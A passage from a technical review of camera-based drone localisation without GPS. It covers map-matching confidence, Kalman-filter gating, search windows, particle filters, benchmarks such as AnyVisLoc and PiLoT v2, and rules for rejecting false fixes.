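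Sharma varied the LightGlue threshold for accepting point pairs, and the default of 0.5 gave the smallest error. Lowering it to 0.3 let 96.8% of matches succeed but raised the fused error to 3.74 metres because more wrong pairs got through. Raising it to 0.7 cut the success rate to 63.1% and raised the error to 4.87 metres because the drone spent longer on odometry alone. Sharma appears to have compared the thresholds on the same flights that supply the headline result, so the error might be slightly higher on a new flight. Another variant used only matches with a score above 0.5. Its largest error was 8.14 metres, compared with 7.82 metres for a fixed variance without the filter. Rejecting doubtful matches can therefore increase the largest error, at least on flights where even the doubtful ones were never far wrong.

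The flights lasted 47 minutes in total and covered about 9 kilometres. No matching error exceeded 10 metres, so there were no gross false fixes. This is encouraging, but 47 minutes is too short to show that such failures are rare. If they occur at random, seeing none in that time is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly four an hour.

*Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* computes its success rate and mean error only over the parts of each flight where the track had not drifted. This makes its evaluation even less informative than NGPS's, which includes the periods when matching failed and the system relied on odometry alone.

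### A good match in the wrong place

Suppose the match with a score of 0.68 is 40 metres wrong. No error like this occurred on the five flights, but an orchard or an estate of identical houses could plausibly cause one. It is close to the largest error one match can have when the window is correctly centred, because the window extends only 45 metres to each side.

Consider first a filter that had a fix recently and gives its prediction a standard deviation of 5 metres. An innovation gate divides the disagreement by the combined standard deviation:

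40 / √(25 + 2.2) = 7.7

A gate of five standard deviations rejects the match. After a long period without fixes, the standard deviation of the prediction might be 20 metres:

40 / √(400 + 2.2) = 2.0

The same gate now accepts the match easily. The estimate moves 39.8 metres, and the filter then reports a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The gate starts accepting the match when the prediction's standard deviation reaches about 8 metres. A drone could reach that level in practice, since odometry alone had a root-mean-square error of 10 metres on these flights, and Sharma's forum post mentions accumulated drift of tens of metres at high altitude.

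A low confidence score would protect the drone less after the long outage than when its position is already well known. If this match had the lowest possible score, its standard deviation would be 10 metres. With a prediction whose standard deviation is 5 metres, the estimate would move by only 8 metres. After the long outage, the prediction's standard deviation is 20 metres, so even a very doubtful match would count as more precise, and the estimate would still move by 32 metres.

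In other systems too, a frame can pass a geometric check and still give a wrong position. *AeroMap3D* (2026) combines a learned matcher with elevation data and building outlines, and uses the buildings to remove unreliable point pairs before the geometric check. At eight sites around Austin, Texas, 99.2% of frames passed the check, but the system localised only 95.69% successfully. At least 3.5% of frames therefore passed but gave a position outside the limit for success. Errors of a few metres would be much easier to tolerate than errors of 40 metres.

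### The gates in NGPS and its autopilot

The published NGPS algorithm has no innovation gate. Its filter accepts any match that passes the image checks, so the 40-metre error would move the estimate by 37 metres even when the prediction was accurate to 5 metres. Gates are not unusual in this kind of software. *IMU, Wheel Encoder, GPS, and Visual SLAM Fusion in ROS 2* (Kharwar, 2026) describes an open-source filter that applies one to every sensor. That filter also adjusts each sensor's stated noise according to how far its measurements have differed from the predictions, which NGPS's score does not take into account.

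One reasonable argument for leaving the gate out is that a gated filter rejects correct fixes if it understates its uncertainty. The NGPS filter may do so. It takes in odometry positions 10 to 20 times a second, each with the odometry's own stated error, and Sharma does not report how the filter's uncertainty changes when matching fails. If that uncertainty were 2 metres when the drone had drifted 15 metres, a gate of five standard deviations would reject a correct match, at 6 standard deviations, and the drone would go on drifting.

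A gate also doesn't guarantee that outliers stay out. *Evolution of Robust Navigation Towards the Aerial Environment* (García Samartín, Ferrero Micó and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack that fuses satellite, inertial and camera measurements. The team says its filter can reject or down-weight visual outliers by checking innovations. They tested the stack with real navigation hardware and simulated sensors, on tracks of 5 to 6.5 kilometres at heights of 1,000 to 3,000 metres. The root-mean-square error was 15.11 metres with satellites and the inertial unit, 16.30 metres with a camera added, and 32.09 metres with the camera and inertial unit alone. When satellites were available, adding the camera slightly increased the error on average, though it slightly reduced it at two of the three heights.

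Unlike drift, the error in those tests did not grow steadily with time. García Samartín and colleagues attribute much of it to occasional visual outliers, and say the main improvement needed is better outlier rejection. The simulation assumed flat ground, sunny weather and no vibration, so real flights could well produce more outliers. However, its camera images came from satellite pictures of different years, so they included some realistic changes on the ground.

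In the NGPS stack, ArduPilot's own filter could provide a second gate, but it never receives the individual map matches and so cannot test them. Sharma first tried to feed both odometry and map matches into that filter, but the extra load triggered errors in the autopilot's watchdog, which monitors whether the software is keeping up. NGPS therefore fuses them on a separate computer and sends ArduPilot the blended horizontal position and velocity. Height comes from a barometer, a rangefinder or terrain data, so a false match does not directly corrupt it.

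The ArduPilot guide that describes the gate for GPS positions doesn't give a default size or cover positions from a camera. The gate of five in the illustration is PX4's default for vision and may differ from the gate ArduPilot uses here.

The confidence score may also not reach the autopilot. NGPS sends its position over a link called DDS. ArduPilot's *AP_DDS_External_Odom.cpp*, which receives external odometry over this link, sets the position error to zero, with the comment "trust the data as-is". If NGPS uses this route, the autopilot receives the same stated error after a poor match as after an excellent one. The code also assumes that the incoming position is continuous and never resets. That holds for pure odometry, but the position can jump when NGPS corrects it from a map.

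In a forum post, Sharma discusses jumps in connection with another kind of correction and suggests blending large corrections in gradually. This would make flight smoother but a false fix harder to catch. If NGPS spread a 40-metre error over 20 seconds at ten updates a second, each update would shift the position by 20 centimetres, and the autopilot's gate would probably accept each one.

The autopilot can also switch from a good camera position to a bad GPS position. In *EKF3*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, one user reports that a vehicle held its position well on visual odometry while GPS was unavailable. When GPS came back with an error of about 300 metres, the estimate jumped to the GPS position and the vehicle became unstable. The cause is uncertain, partly because the user was sending the visual data in a GPS-like format. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* includes an option for flights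 where the operator expects jamming. With this option on, if GPS is lost for more than two seconds, it must pass the pre-flight quality checks again before the filter uses it, provided that the vehicle can navigate without GPS. This should stop many bad positions from a recovering receiver, but a spoofed signal can also have good quality figures.

### Errors that move the search window

NGPS places each search window relative to the last match, so a false match also misplaces the next window. After an error of 40 metres, the drone's true position is only 5 metres inside the edge of the window, and roughly half of the camera image falls outside it. A second error in the same direction would put the true position outside the window. Sharma acknowledges that the window's size limits recovery from large jumps.

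A long gap between matches can have the same effect without any false match. The published formula multiplies the current velocity by the time since the last match, as if the drone had flown in a straight line. If matching fails for 30 seconds at 4 metres per second and the drone turns from east to north halfway through, it ends up 60 metres east and 60 metres north of the last match, but the formula puts the window 120 metres north. The drone is outside the window even if its velocity estimate is perfect. In ordinary flight, the moving window is still much better than a fixed one. At 4 metres per second, 84.7% of matches succeeded with it, compared with 64.3% when the window stayed centred on the last known position.

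Many map matchers need a starting estimate. *PiLoT v2* (2026) notes that recent methods typically get one from image retrieval, sensor data or a noisy position, then refine it. Because NGPS takes no satellite positions, a spoofer cannot move its search window once it is running from a correct start. The stack García Samartín and colleagues describe is more exposed, because it fuses satellite positions and uses the filter's estimate to narrow the map search. Its receiver includes spoofing detection, but this would have to work before the estimate had moved far.

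In this hypothetical example, a stack of that kind uses NGPS's 90-metre window. A spoofer gradually shifts the satellite-derived position, and the filter's estimate shifts with it. The receiver then detects the problem, and the camera takes over.

If the shift is 30 metres, the true place is still inside the window and the matcher can find it. But the filter has been using satellite fixes that looked good, so its estimate may have a standard deviation of only 2 metres. The correct match, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, differs from that estimate by 12 combined standard deviations, and a gate of five rejects it. The filter starts to accept correct matches only when the standard deviation of its estimate has grown to nearly 6 metres. In this case, the widening of the gate over time, which let the false match through earlier, allows the drone to recover.

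With a shift of 300 metres, the window contains only the wrong piece of ground. At best, the matcher finds nothing. If something in the window resembles the view below the drone, the matcher returns a position within about 45 metres of the spoofed one in each direction, which is a common-cause failure. The gate is of little use because it compares the match with the same estimate that placed the window. Once the filter's standard deviation passes about 9 metres, a gate of five standard deviations accepts matches all the way to the window's edges along either axis.

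A larger search region is more likely to contain the true location, so the system depends less on the starting estimate. *SatFix* searches satellite images up to 10.7 times as long on each side as those in the dataset it builds on, or about 114 times the area. A larger region also contains more places that look alike, which makes matching harder.

### Keeping several possible positions

NGPS keeps only one position after each match. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* instead uses a particle filter, which spreads many candidate positions over the map. The filter moves all the candidates with each flight command, then gives more weight to those where the map resembles the camera image. If an image fits two villages equally well, the filter keeps the candidates at both until later images show which is right.

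*Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* compared this particle filter with a system that keeps a single position estimate, using simulated flights from an unknown start to a known goal. With maps a few years old, the particle filter reached the goal in 91% of flights and the single-estimate system in 51%. With maps from before a natural disaster and camera images from after it, the rates were 60% and 8%. Where buildings had disappeared, map matching gave the single-estimate system "a confident but wrong constraint", and the system had no other candidate position to compare with it.

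The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping several candidates, because the single-estimate system used SIFT for odometry while the particle filter used descriptions from a large neural network. The single-estimate system also had to commit to a starting position from its first image, which NGPS doesn't do. The camera images were crops of aerial and satellite pictures, without tilt or motion blur. Still, the fall from 51% to 8% suggests that a single-estimate system is very vulnerable to an out-of-date map.

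The paper also derives a limit on what any such filter can do. Let δ measure how badly the old map describes the true place, and Δ how badly it describes some wrong place, both relative to what the camera actually records. On average, one image then contributes evidence against the wrong place of

D = Δ − δ

If D is positive, the wrong candidate loses weight as images accumulate. If the ground has changed so much that the old map fits the wrong place better, D is negative, and each further image on average adds weight to the wrong candidate. The route matters only because D is larger over some ground than over other ground.

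An autopilot needs a single position to steer by, even while several candidates remain. The particle filter in these tests used the weighted average of the candidates, which can fall between two groups, where the drone is very unlikely to be. In open air, this mostly makes the drone fly farther. For flight near obstacles, the paper recommends either an explicit safety constraint or an estimate that stays close to one of the groups, such as the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total weighted distance to all the candidates.

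## AnyVisLoc: accuracy under changed views, old maps and bare terrain

The NGPS flights lasted 47 minutes, and the camera always pointed straight down. Learned matchers often do worse when the view, the map or the ground differs from their training images, and a few flights are not enough to measure by how much. Ye, Teng and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, the AnyVisLoc benchmark, in *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization*. Their best combination of methods located 74.1% of the images to within 5 metres using a detailed aerial map, but only 18.5% using a satellite map.

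### Images, maps and scoring

AnyVisLoc consists of 18,000 photographs taken by seven models of DJI drone in 25 areas across 15 Chinese cities. The scenes range from dense city blocks to farmland and mountains, photographed in several seasons, in rain and at night. The drones flew at 30 to 300 metres with the camera pitched 20 to 90 degrees below the horizon, where 90 degrees is straight down.

The benchmark supplies an aerial map and a satellite map of each area. The aerial map combines photographs from the team's flights into one image with 7-centimetre pixels, and gives a surface height about every metre. The satellite map uses older Google Earth images with 20-centimetre pixels. Its heights come from a public elevation model with one value every 30 metres, so a single height can cover a building and the street beside it.

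The software first uses the drone's altitude, camera pitch and heading to bring the photograph and the map to roughly the same scale and rotation. A retrieval network then selects the five map tiles most similar to the photograph, and the software keeps the tile in which the matcher finds the most inliers. The elevation model gives every matched map point a height, so the software can solve for the camera position from which those points would appear where the photograph shows them. Unlike the homography in NGPS, this calculation does not assume flat ground.

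The score is the share of images with a small enough horizontal error:

A@T = 100% × N_T / N

*N* is the number of images, and *N_T* is the number whose estimated position is within *T* metres of the true position. The drone is always inside the area the map covers.

Ye and colleagues compared 14 retrieval methods and 19 matchers on a subset of the images, using the aerial map. The best retrieval network, CAMP, ranked the right tile first for 62.4% of images, compared with 0.3% for a simple correlation of pixel brightness. When CAMP chose the tiles, the learned matcher RoMa placed 73.9% of images within 5 metres. SuperPoint with LightGlue, the pair of networks used in NGPS, placed 55.7%, and the hand-designed SIFT placed 52.5%. RoMa took 0.66 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, almost nine times as long as SuperPoint with LightGlue, so a small drone may have to use a less accurate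 matcher than RoMa, which produced the headline figure.

### The remaining quarter

CAMP and RoMa together gave the 74.1% result on the full set of images. Subtracting the published scores from one another shows where the other images ended up:

| Map | Within 5 m | 5 to 10 m | 10 to 20 m | Beyond 20 m, or no position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 74.1% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Satellite | 18.5% | 20.2% | 19.8% | 41.5% |

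On the aerial map, more than three quarters of the misses were within 20 metres, so most misses were noisy matches. The 5.8% of images in the last column matter more for safety, but the score does not separate images that produced no position from those that produced a position far from the true one.

At least some of the failures are probably positions far from the true one. Ye and colleagues show the positions computed from the highly ranked tiles for one photograph. The first, second and fourth tiles give errors of 1.4, 2.1 and 3.8 metres. The third overlaps too little with the photograph, but the software still computes a position from it, with an error of 649 metres. In this case, choosing the tile with the most inliers would presumably discard the bad result.

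Choosing among several tiles generally helps. With a faster matcher than RoMa, using only the top-ranked tile located 84.0% of images within 20 metres, and choosing among five tiles located 91.5%. Trying every tile in the map raised the figure only to 92.6% and took ten seconds per image. An exhaustive search always includes the right tile, so better retrieval could not have fixed the remaining 7.4%. For those images, the matcher either failed on the right tile or found more inliers on a wrong one.

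The satellite map is older and coarser, its colours and lighting differ from the drone's photographs, and its elevation data are poor. Ye and colleagues do not test these differences separately, so the drop from 74.1% to 18.5% cannot be attributed to the map's age alone.

Removing the elevation data makes the problem even harder. *SatFix*, the network that estimates a position directly from a satellite picture, had a median error of 45.66 metres from one slanted image in a region about 630 metres across. It placed 17.34% of images within 10 metres of their true positions. With nine views of the same scene, the median error fell to 21.96 metres. The network always outputs the most probable position in the region, so every failure in this test was a wrong or noisy position rather than a missing one. The drone images were computer renderings from Google Earth.

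### Camera angle, height and building sides

In AnyVisLoc, accuracy fell as the camera tilted from straight down towards the horizon. A slanted photograph of a town shows many walls and windows, while a map made from above shows mostly roofs and streets. Many of the photograph's most distinctive points therefore have no counterpart in the map, and the matcher may pair them with the wrong points.

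A slanted view also makes the assumed scale more sensitive to errors. The distance from the camera to the ground along its line of sight is

distance = altitude / sin(pitch)

If the software assumes a pitch of 80 degrees when the true pitch is 90, the distance is wrong by only 1.5%, but if it assumes 20 degrees when the true pitch is 30, the distance comes out 46% too long and the software compares the photograph with a map at the wrong scale. Random pitch errors still did limited harm on average. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 degrees lowered the share of position estimates within 5 metres of the true location from 74.6% to 72.1%, and errors of 30 degrees lowered it to 69.7%.

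An altitude error changes the distance proportionally, and Ye and colleagues describe its effect as small. They do not report how accuracy varied with flight height, which affects how much detail each image contains, as the extra NGPS failures at 150 metres suggest. A related method recognises ground from an earlier flight. One manufacturer states in *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) that the drone must fly at between half and twice the height of that flight.

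The AnyVisLoc team later tackled the problem of building sides. Ye, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *DECO*, use a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, and calculate from the depths which way each surface faces. Every point then gets a score

w = a × ρ

where *a* is 1 for a level surface such as a flat roof and 0 for a vertical wall, and ρ ranks how distinctive the point is. The software passes only the 1,024 points with the highest scores to the matcher.

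DECO improved accuracy in all four urban AnyVisLoc scenes on which it was tested with SuperPoint and LightGlue. In the scene where the camera pointed less than 30 degrees below the horizon in nearly all the photographs, the share of images located within 3 metres rose from 48.4% to 58.6%. The gains in the other three scenes were 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points. On a German and American dataset of mostly steep views, where walls are less of a problem, the gains were under one percentage point. DECO therefore reduces the weakness it was designed to address, although about two in five images in the hardest scene still had errors of more than 3 metres.

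A slanted view seems to make matches harder to find but to allow a more precise position once the software has found them. On synthetic flights, *PiLoT v2* placed 85.2% of frames within 1 metre and 1 degree when the camera pitch ranged from 40 to 90 degrees, but only 49.2% when it stayed between 70 and 90. All the other methods compared showed the same pattern. This is probably because, from straight above, a small tilt of the camera and a small sideways movement change the image in nearly the same way, so the software has trouble telling them apart. At a limit of 3 metres and 3 degrees, PiLoT v2 succeeded on more than 99% of frames in both ranges.

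### Errors in the assumed heading

Large heading errors did more damage in AnyVisLoc than pitch errors. The team added random errors to the heading before the software rotated the images:

| Standard deviation of heading error | Within 5 m | Within 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 74.6% | 94.2% |
| 10° | 72.7% | 92.8% |
| 30° | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| 60° | 48.9% | 70.0% |

A working compass normally has an error within the range covered by the top half of this table. After a compass fault, the share of images with a position error above 20 metres, or with no position at all, could rise about fivefold, to 30%. A fault would also affect successive images in the same way, whereas the test drew a new random error for each image.

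Matchers differ greatly in how much rotation they tolerate. Spagnolo and colleagues tested five matchers on odometry, using three synthetic flights of 57 to 84 kilometres over Ljubljana, Graz and Venice. RoMa gave the best tracks, followed by SIFT. SuperPoint gave the worst, whether paired with LightGlue or its predecessor SuperGlue, partly because both combinations failed when the camera turned by more than about 45 degrees between images. Those failures were rare, but a large error in one estimated turn throws off the rest of the track. With LightGlue, five image pairs in two flights of 3,000 images each had fewer than eight matched points.

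The odometry comparison also found a weakness that a better matcher would not fix. Many odometry programs fit a general three-dimensional model of camera motion, which becomes unreliable when all the visible points lie almost in one plane, as points on the ground do when seen from high up. With SuperPoint and SuperGlue over Venice, switching to a model that assumes flat ground reduced the average rotation error from 1.26 to 0.10 degrees.

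In the main DECO tests of map matching, Ye and colleagues avoided the rotation problem by turning the map to the drone's true heading. They also cropped the map to an area only slightly larger than the photograph and nearly centred on the right place. In a further test without the rotation, the share of first-scene images located to within 3 metres fell from 99.7% to 37.3%, even with DECO. With the correct heading but a larger search area, the share fell to 85.3%.

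The same test shows that the inlier share can be a poor indicator of such a failure. In the fourth scene, SuperPoint and LightGlue without DECO placed 90.0% of images within 3 metres when the map was correctly rotated and 33.5% when it was not, yet the average inlier share fell only from 12.2% to 11.7%. This average omits images with too few matches to attempt a position, so it excludes those failures. NGPS takes 40% of its confidence score from the inlier share, and that part of the score would hardly have changed in a case like this.

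Comparing scenes by inlier share would be misleading too. With DECO, the scene with the most slanted views had an average inlier share of 23.6%, and 58.6% of its images were located to within 3 metres. The fourth scene had a lower average share, 13.4%, but 91.8% of its images were located to within 3 metres.

### Training data and the age of the map

The AnyVisLoc results depend partly on the networks' training data. For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues used the networks as released, without retraining them on AnyVisLoc images. The retrieval networks had been trained on images of university buildings rendered from Google Earth. DenseUAV, a network designed mainly for straight-down views, ranked the right tile first for 51.6% of images, about 11 percentage points behind CAMP.

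More varied training does not always help. A version of LightGlue trained on a wide range of internet videos placed 62.4% of images within 5 metres, against 55.7% for the standard version, but the same kind of training lowered RoMa's result from 73.9% to 68.2%. A developer who retrains a matcher therefore has to test it again on drone images rather than rely on another network's results.

*PiLoT v2* trained its network on pairs of slanted drone views and straight-down map views. In one of its tests, this raised the share of frames within 3 metres and 3 degrees from 68.8% to 89.1%. The system follows a video from frame to frame. Starting from the previous position, it tries 1,210 nearby combinations of position and heading and refines the best of them against the map. It also uses the direction of gravity from the inertial sensors and a laser measurement of the distance to the ground.

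One test set has a gap of about two years between the map and the flights, with changes in season, light and buildings. It contains 6,300 images over 4.17 square kilometres of Changsha, China. PiLoT v2 had a median error of 1.577 metres there and placed 96.8% of frames within 5 metres and 5 degrees. About 90 frames were outside 10 metres or 10 degrees, but none exceeded 20 metres or 20 degrees. Without the 1,210 starting combinations, the tracker exceeded 20 metres or 20 degrees 28 times.

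This is good evidence that a map matcher can still work after two years of ordinary change. It also suggests that map age alone does not explain the poor results with satellite maps in AnyVisLoc. But the comparison is limited because PiLoT v2 had a detailed aerial map with accurate heights and started each flight from a roughly known position, which in practice would be the last reliable satellite fix. The combinations extend only 10 metres in each direction, which is not far enough to recover from a badly spoofed fix.

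### Season, snow and night

AnyVisLoc includes several seasons but gives no separate score for any of them. The most direct evidence on snow comes from a ground robot. *One year in a forest* (2026) compared three camera-based methods of estimating motion and identified flat, featureless snow as the main source of their drift. The error of one of them, the learned system DROID-SLAM, exceeded 30% in winter but fell to 5% when the data contained at least 0.6 parts summer for each part winter. In winter the network gave little weight to the lower half of the image, where the snow was. Odometry over snow therefore usually produces a noisy estimate that drifts quickly. A drone looking down at a snowfield could do worse than the robot, which could still see trees in the upper half of its images.

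For map matching between seasons, the more likely result is no match, though the evidence is weaker. Shafferman, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, note that learned matchers degrade when a scene's appearance changes greatly. Their method instead compares how objects such as trees and boulders are arranged. On tests that included flights in different seasons, it improved recall, the share of possible matches that a method finds, by up to 69% over older methods. It accepts a match only if enough objects agree in their spacing, so an operator can raise the threshold to get fewer wrong matches, but will miss more correct ones. However, these tests matched one flight to another, and matching a flight to a satellite map would probably be harder.

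Accuracy at night depends on how much light remains. *PiLoT v2* was slightly less precise in synthetic night scenes than in sunshine, placing 64.5% of frames within 1 metre and 1 degree, compared with 72.5%. In both conditions, it placed almost 100% within 5 metres and 5 degrees. But a rendered night scene may keep detail that a real camera would lose over unlit countryside. The Changsha flights include some real night footage, but it has no separate score.

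When it is too dark for the camera to pick out points, the system produces no match, and odometry stops as well. Train García and colleagues say their visual odometry works only with enough light. They trained their map matcher on thermal as well as daylight images so that it could also be used at night, but they do not report its accuracy at night.

### Outdated and damaged ground

Ordinary change usually leaves enough of a scene intact for matching. A new building or a cleared forest removes some good pairs of points, but the remaining pairs still fit one camera position. The mostly small errors at Changsha are consistent with this. Change usually makes the match noisy, or prevents a match where it covers most of the image.

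Severe damage is more dangerous. In the simulated flights with pre-disaster maps in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, map matching sometimes gave the single-estimate system a wrong position with high confidence. This is the best available indication of what might happen over war-damaged ground. Neither AnyVisLoc nor the PiLoT v2 tests include such ground, so the rate of wrong matches there is unknown. Shelling may also change an area again within days, before anyone can update the map.

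One alternative is to match the layout of buildings, which does not depend on colour, light or season. Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, detect buildings in the camera images, collect them over many frames, and compare the triangles between neighbouring buildings with a public database of building outlines. Their system found the right location, to within 100 metres, on all seven test flights when it searched 254 square kilometres, and on five of the seven when it searched 452 square kilometres. The method tolerates an occasional missed building because only the triangles next to the gap change shape. In a street where half the buildings have collapsed, few of the original triangles would remain, so the method would probably find no match in the places where the photographic map is also least reliable.

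### Farmland and open water

Fields with similar crops and straight edges have few points that identify a single place. Terlizzi and Fathian note that matching from a single image can be ambiguous over repetitive or weakly structured ground, because several locations may look alike. The NGPS farmland flight had missing and low-confidence matches but no gross errors, although its small search window left little chance of confusing distant fields. Missing and noisy matches are probably the usual result over farmland, with an occasional wrong match where two fields look the same. AnyVisLoc includes farmland images but gives no score for them.

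Map matching usually finds no match over open water, and Train García and colleagues list oceans and deserts among the difficult cases. The moving surface can also cause large errors in odometry. A swell with a period of six seconds travels at about 9 metres per second, so software that treated its crests as fixed ground would put the drone more than 500 metres out after a minute. Because the crests all move in a similar direction, the tracked points could be consistent with one another and still give the wrong motion. The motion sensors can expose this error until their own drift becomes too large.

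A recent trial suggests that odometry over water can produce a usable, slowly drifting position estimate in at least some conditions. The US Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace flew a ScanEagle drone for six hours off San Clemente Island, California, and simulated the loss of GPS, according to Łysoń (2026), in *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył*. Rhoman reports drift below 0.5% of the distance flown, or less than 500 metres after 100 kilometres. Łysoń points out that the developers have not said how much of the six hours the drone flew without GPS, or given detailed results for night or especially rough seas.

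### From a benchmark average to a particular route

On the aerial map, AnyVisLoc's best method failed 5.8% of the time at the 20-metre limit, averaged over easy and hard places. If each of the 25 areas supplied the same number of images, the method could have failed 5.8% of the time in every area, or 2% of the time in 24 areas and 97% of the time in one. In the second case, a drone whose route lay entirely inside that one area would almost never get a good fix.

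In the published results for SuperPoint and LightGlue, the share of images localised to within 3 metres was 95.3%, 48.4%, 77.8% and 90.0% in the four urban scenes. Across all images from these scenes it was 85%, which is a failure rate of 15%. An operator who expected that rate in the second scene would have met more than three times as many failures, because the rate there was 51.6%.

Even a correct failure rate for a route doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a drone flies for an hour at 15 metres per second, attempts one match a second, and gets no match on 5.8% of attempts, or about 209 missing fixes. If these are scattered, most gaps last only a second or two and odometry covers them easily. If they all occur over one lake or snowfield, the drone flies 3.1 kilometres without a fix. With odometry drift of 1% of the distance, the figure Train García and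 colleagues give for their system, it would be about 31 metres off by the end of that stretch. The drift would probably be larger, because surfaces that prevent matching often degrade odometry too.

Failures occur in consecutive frames because a drone captures many frames while crossing a field, and darkness or a compass fault can last for the rest of the flight.

Neither of the main tests measures these runs. AnyVisLoc scores each photograph on its own. *PiLoT v2* uses continuous video, but whenever a method's error exceeds 20 metres or 20 degrees, the test restarts that method from the true position at the next frame. PiLoT v2 needed no restarts, so its results are unaffected. One competing method needed 2,399 in about 18,500 frames of real flight. Each restart gave it a correct position, which a drone without satellite positioning would not have, so we can infer little from its score about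 how long it would have stayed lost.

Because bad frames come in runs, the number of frames also overstates the evidence. The 6,300 Changsha images come from a few flights over one small area, and neighbouring frames show almost the same ground, so they provide far less evidence than 6,300 independent trials would. To estimate the risk on a planned route, an operator would need to replay images taken along that route in the expected season and light, and record both the share of bad frames and the longest stretch without a good fix, which indicates how far the drone must fly on odometry alone.

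## SASGeo: when a matcher picks the wrong place and when it should abstain

AnyVisLoc could score each position against the drone's known location. In flight, the software has no such reference, so it must use the match itself and earlier measurements to decide whether to pass the position to the Kalman filter. This decision is hardest when two places on the map look alike.

### Clear images of the wrong place

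Perceptual aliasing occurs when two places look so similar that a matcher can't reliably tell them apart. The matcher can then return the wrong position even when the camera image is sharp and the match is strong. Over an estate with rows of identical houses, a better camera would not help much, because a sharper image would also match the wrong row better.

Retrieval software gives each place in the map a similarity score and picks the place with the highest score. According to *Through the Lens of Doubt* (Miller, Milford and colleagues, 2025), aliasing, where different places look alike, produces a tight cluster of high scores that includes wrong places, whereas changes in light, weather or viewpoint can leave even the right place scoring only slightly higher than the others. The paper adds that simple confidence measures based on these scores tend to be overconfident under aliasing.

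A confidence measure can respond well to bad images and still miss aliasing. *KappaPlace* (2026) describes a learned confidence score and tests it on images degraded with blur, noise, low light, occlusion and other effects. The results suggest that the score can flag such images, but they don't show whether it also flags a sharp image of a street that looks like another one across town.

Matchers on cars have the same problem. Shore, Mendez and Hadfield (2026) report in *TACO* that their matcher, which compares the view from a car with satellite images, can lock onto symmetric structures such as chequerboard junctions and parallel parking bays, with high confidence but the wrong geometry. Their system therefore rejects any match whose heading differs from the compass by more than about 20 degrees. This catches matches rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, but a match to the next row of parking bays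 would pass because its heading is right.

### Matching roads, buildings and water

*SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes matching the layout of lasting features instead of raw appearance. A network first labels the roads, buildings, water and field boundaries in the camera images. The software projects these labels onto a ground plan, combines several frames, and compares the plan with a map that uses the same labels. Agreement raises a candidate location's score and contradiction lowers it, while areas hidden from the camera don't affect it. A further step compares relations between objects, such as the distances between junctions.

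Each feature's weight is the product of its persistence and its distinctiveness, where

distinctiveness = −log(probability of a similar arrangement elsewhere)

An arrangement found at one place in a thousand is about ten times as distinctive as one found at half of all places. A bridge near an unusual junction is long-lasting and helps narrow down the position, whereas a straight road may last for decades but hardly narrows it down.

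To test the idea, Trukhina and Vashkelis generated 30 artificial regions with layers for major and minor roads, buildings, water and field boundaries. They cut out pieces, rotated and rescaled them, hid parts, and altered some features to imitate an outdated map. In each of 220 trials, the software had to pick the right place from ten candidates. The researchers made this harder by choosing wrong candidates whose overall descriptions most resembled that of the right place.

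A single global description of each piece ranked the right place first in 58.6% of trials. Comparing the spatial layout raised this to 94.5% (208 correct trials), and the full version, which adds object relations, persistence weights and allowance for hidden areas, reached 95.5% (210 correct trials). The experiment is good evidence that layout distinguishes places with similar contents, but, as Trukhina and Vashkelis point out, it does not show that the additional steps help.

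The test began with ready-made labels, so it included no photographs, labelling errors, odometry drift or flight. It treated each trial separately and did not test a calibrated rule for rejecting matches. Trukhina and Vashkelis also say that tests are still needed for searches where the true place is not among the candidates. These tests matter because the software then has only wrong places to choose from.

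There is some evidence that matching labels works with real images. Yuan, Dai and colleagues (2025) used labels from drone footage over Hangzhou in *SWA-PF*, a particle filter, which keeps many candidate positions. Their first network mistook some rooftops for ground, which harmed localisation, so they trained another with more classes. On one route at a height of 200 metres, the root-mean-square error was 6.6 metres, though this may be the best of 20 runs. Three networks that treated each frame separately had root-mean-square errors of 66 to 359 metres. The one with the 66-metre error had a median error of only 14 metres, so a minority of very large errors must account for most of the difference.

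The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the filter. Yuan and colleagues also found that matching on a single class always failed, and that their method could not estimate position accurately where buildings or vegetation filled most of the view.

### The acceptance rule

NGPS gives a doubtful match less weight but still uses it, whereas SASGeo would withhold the match if using it is likely to do more harm than good.

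Let *p* be the probability that a match is a false fix, given all the evidence. C_FF is the cost of accepting a false fix and C_MR the cost of rejecting a good one. The other two outcomes, accepting a good fix and rejecting a false one, have no cost in this model. The expected costs are then:

accepting: C_FF × p

rejecting: C_MR × (1 − p)

Accepting is cheaper when C_FF × p < C_MR × (1 − p). Collecting the terms in *p* gives the acceptance rule:

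p < C_MR / (C_FF + C_MR)

If a false fix is 99 times as harmful as a missed good one, a match should be used only when its chance of being wrong is below 1%. The full version of SASGeo was wrong 4.5% of the time in the synthetic trials, so using every match would not meet that threshold. An error rate of 4.5% is low enough only if a false fix is less than 21 times as harmful as a missed good one.

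However, the rule applies to each match, not to the average. If nine matches in ten had a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the tenth had a 40.5% chance, the average would still be 4.5%. The software could then accept the nine and reject the tenth, if it could tell them apart.

Trukhina and Vashkelis don't give values for the two costs. A measure from Yin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization*, can supply rough values if position error is the only concern. It divides the expected squared error after an update by the expected squared error before it. Rejecting the fix leaves the ratio at 1. For one coordinate, with prediction variance *P*, gain *K* and a fix that is wrong by *e*, the ratio is:

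[(1 − K)²P + K²e²] / P

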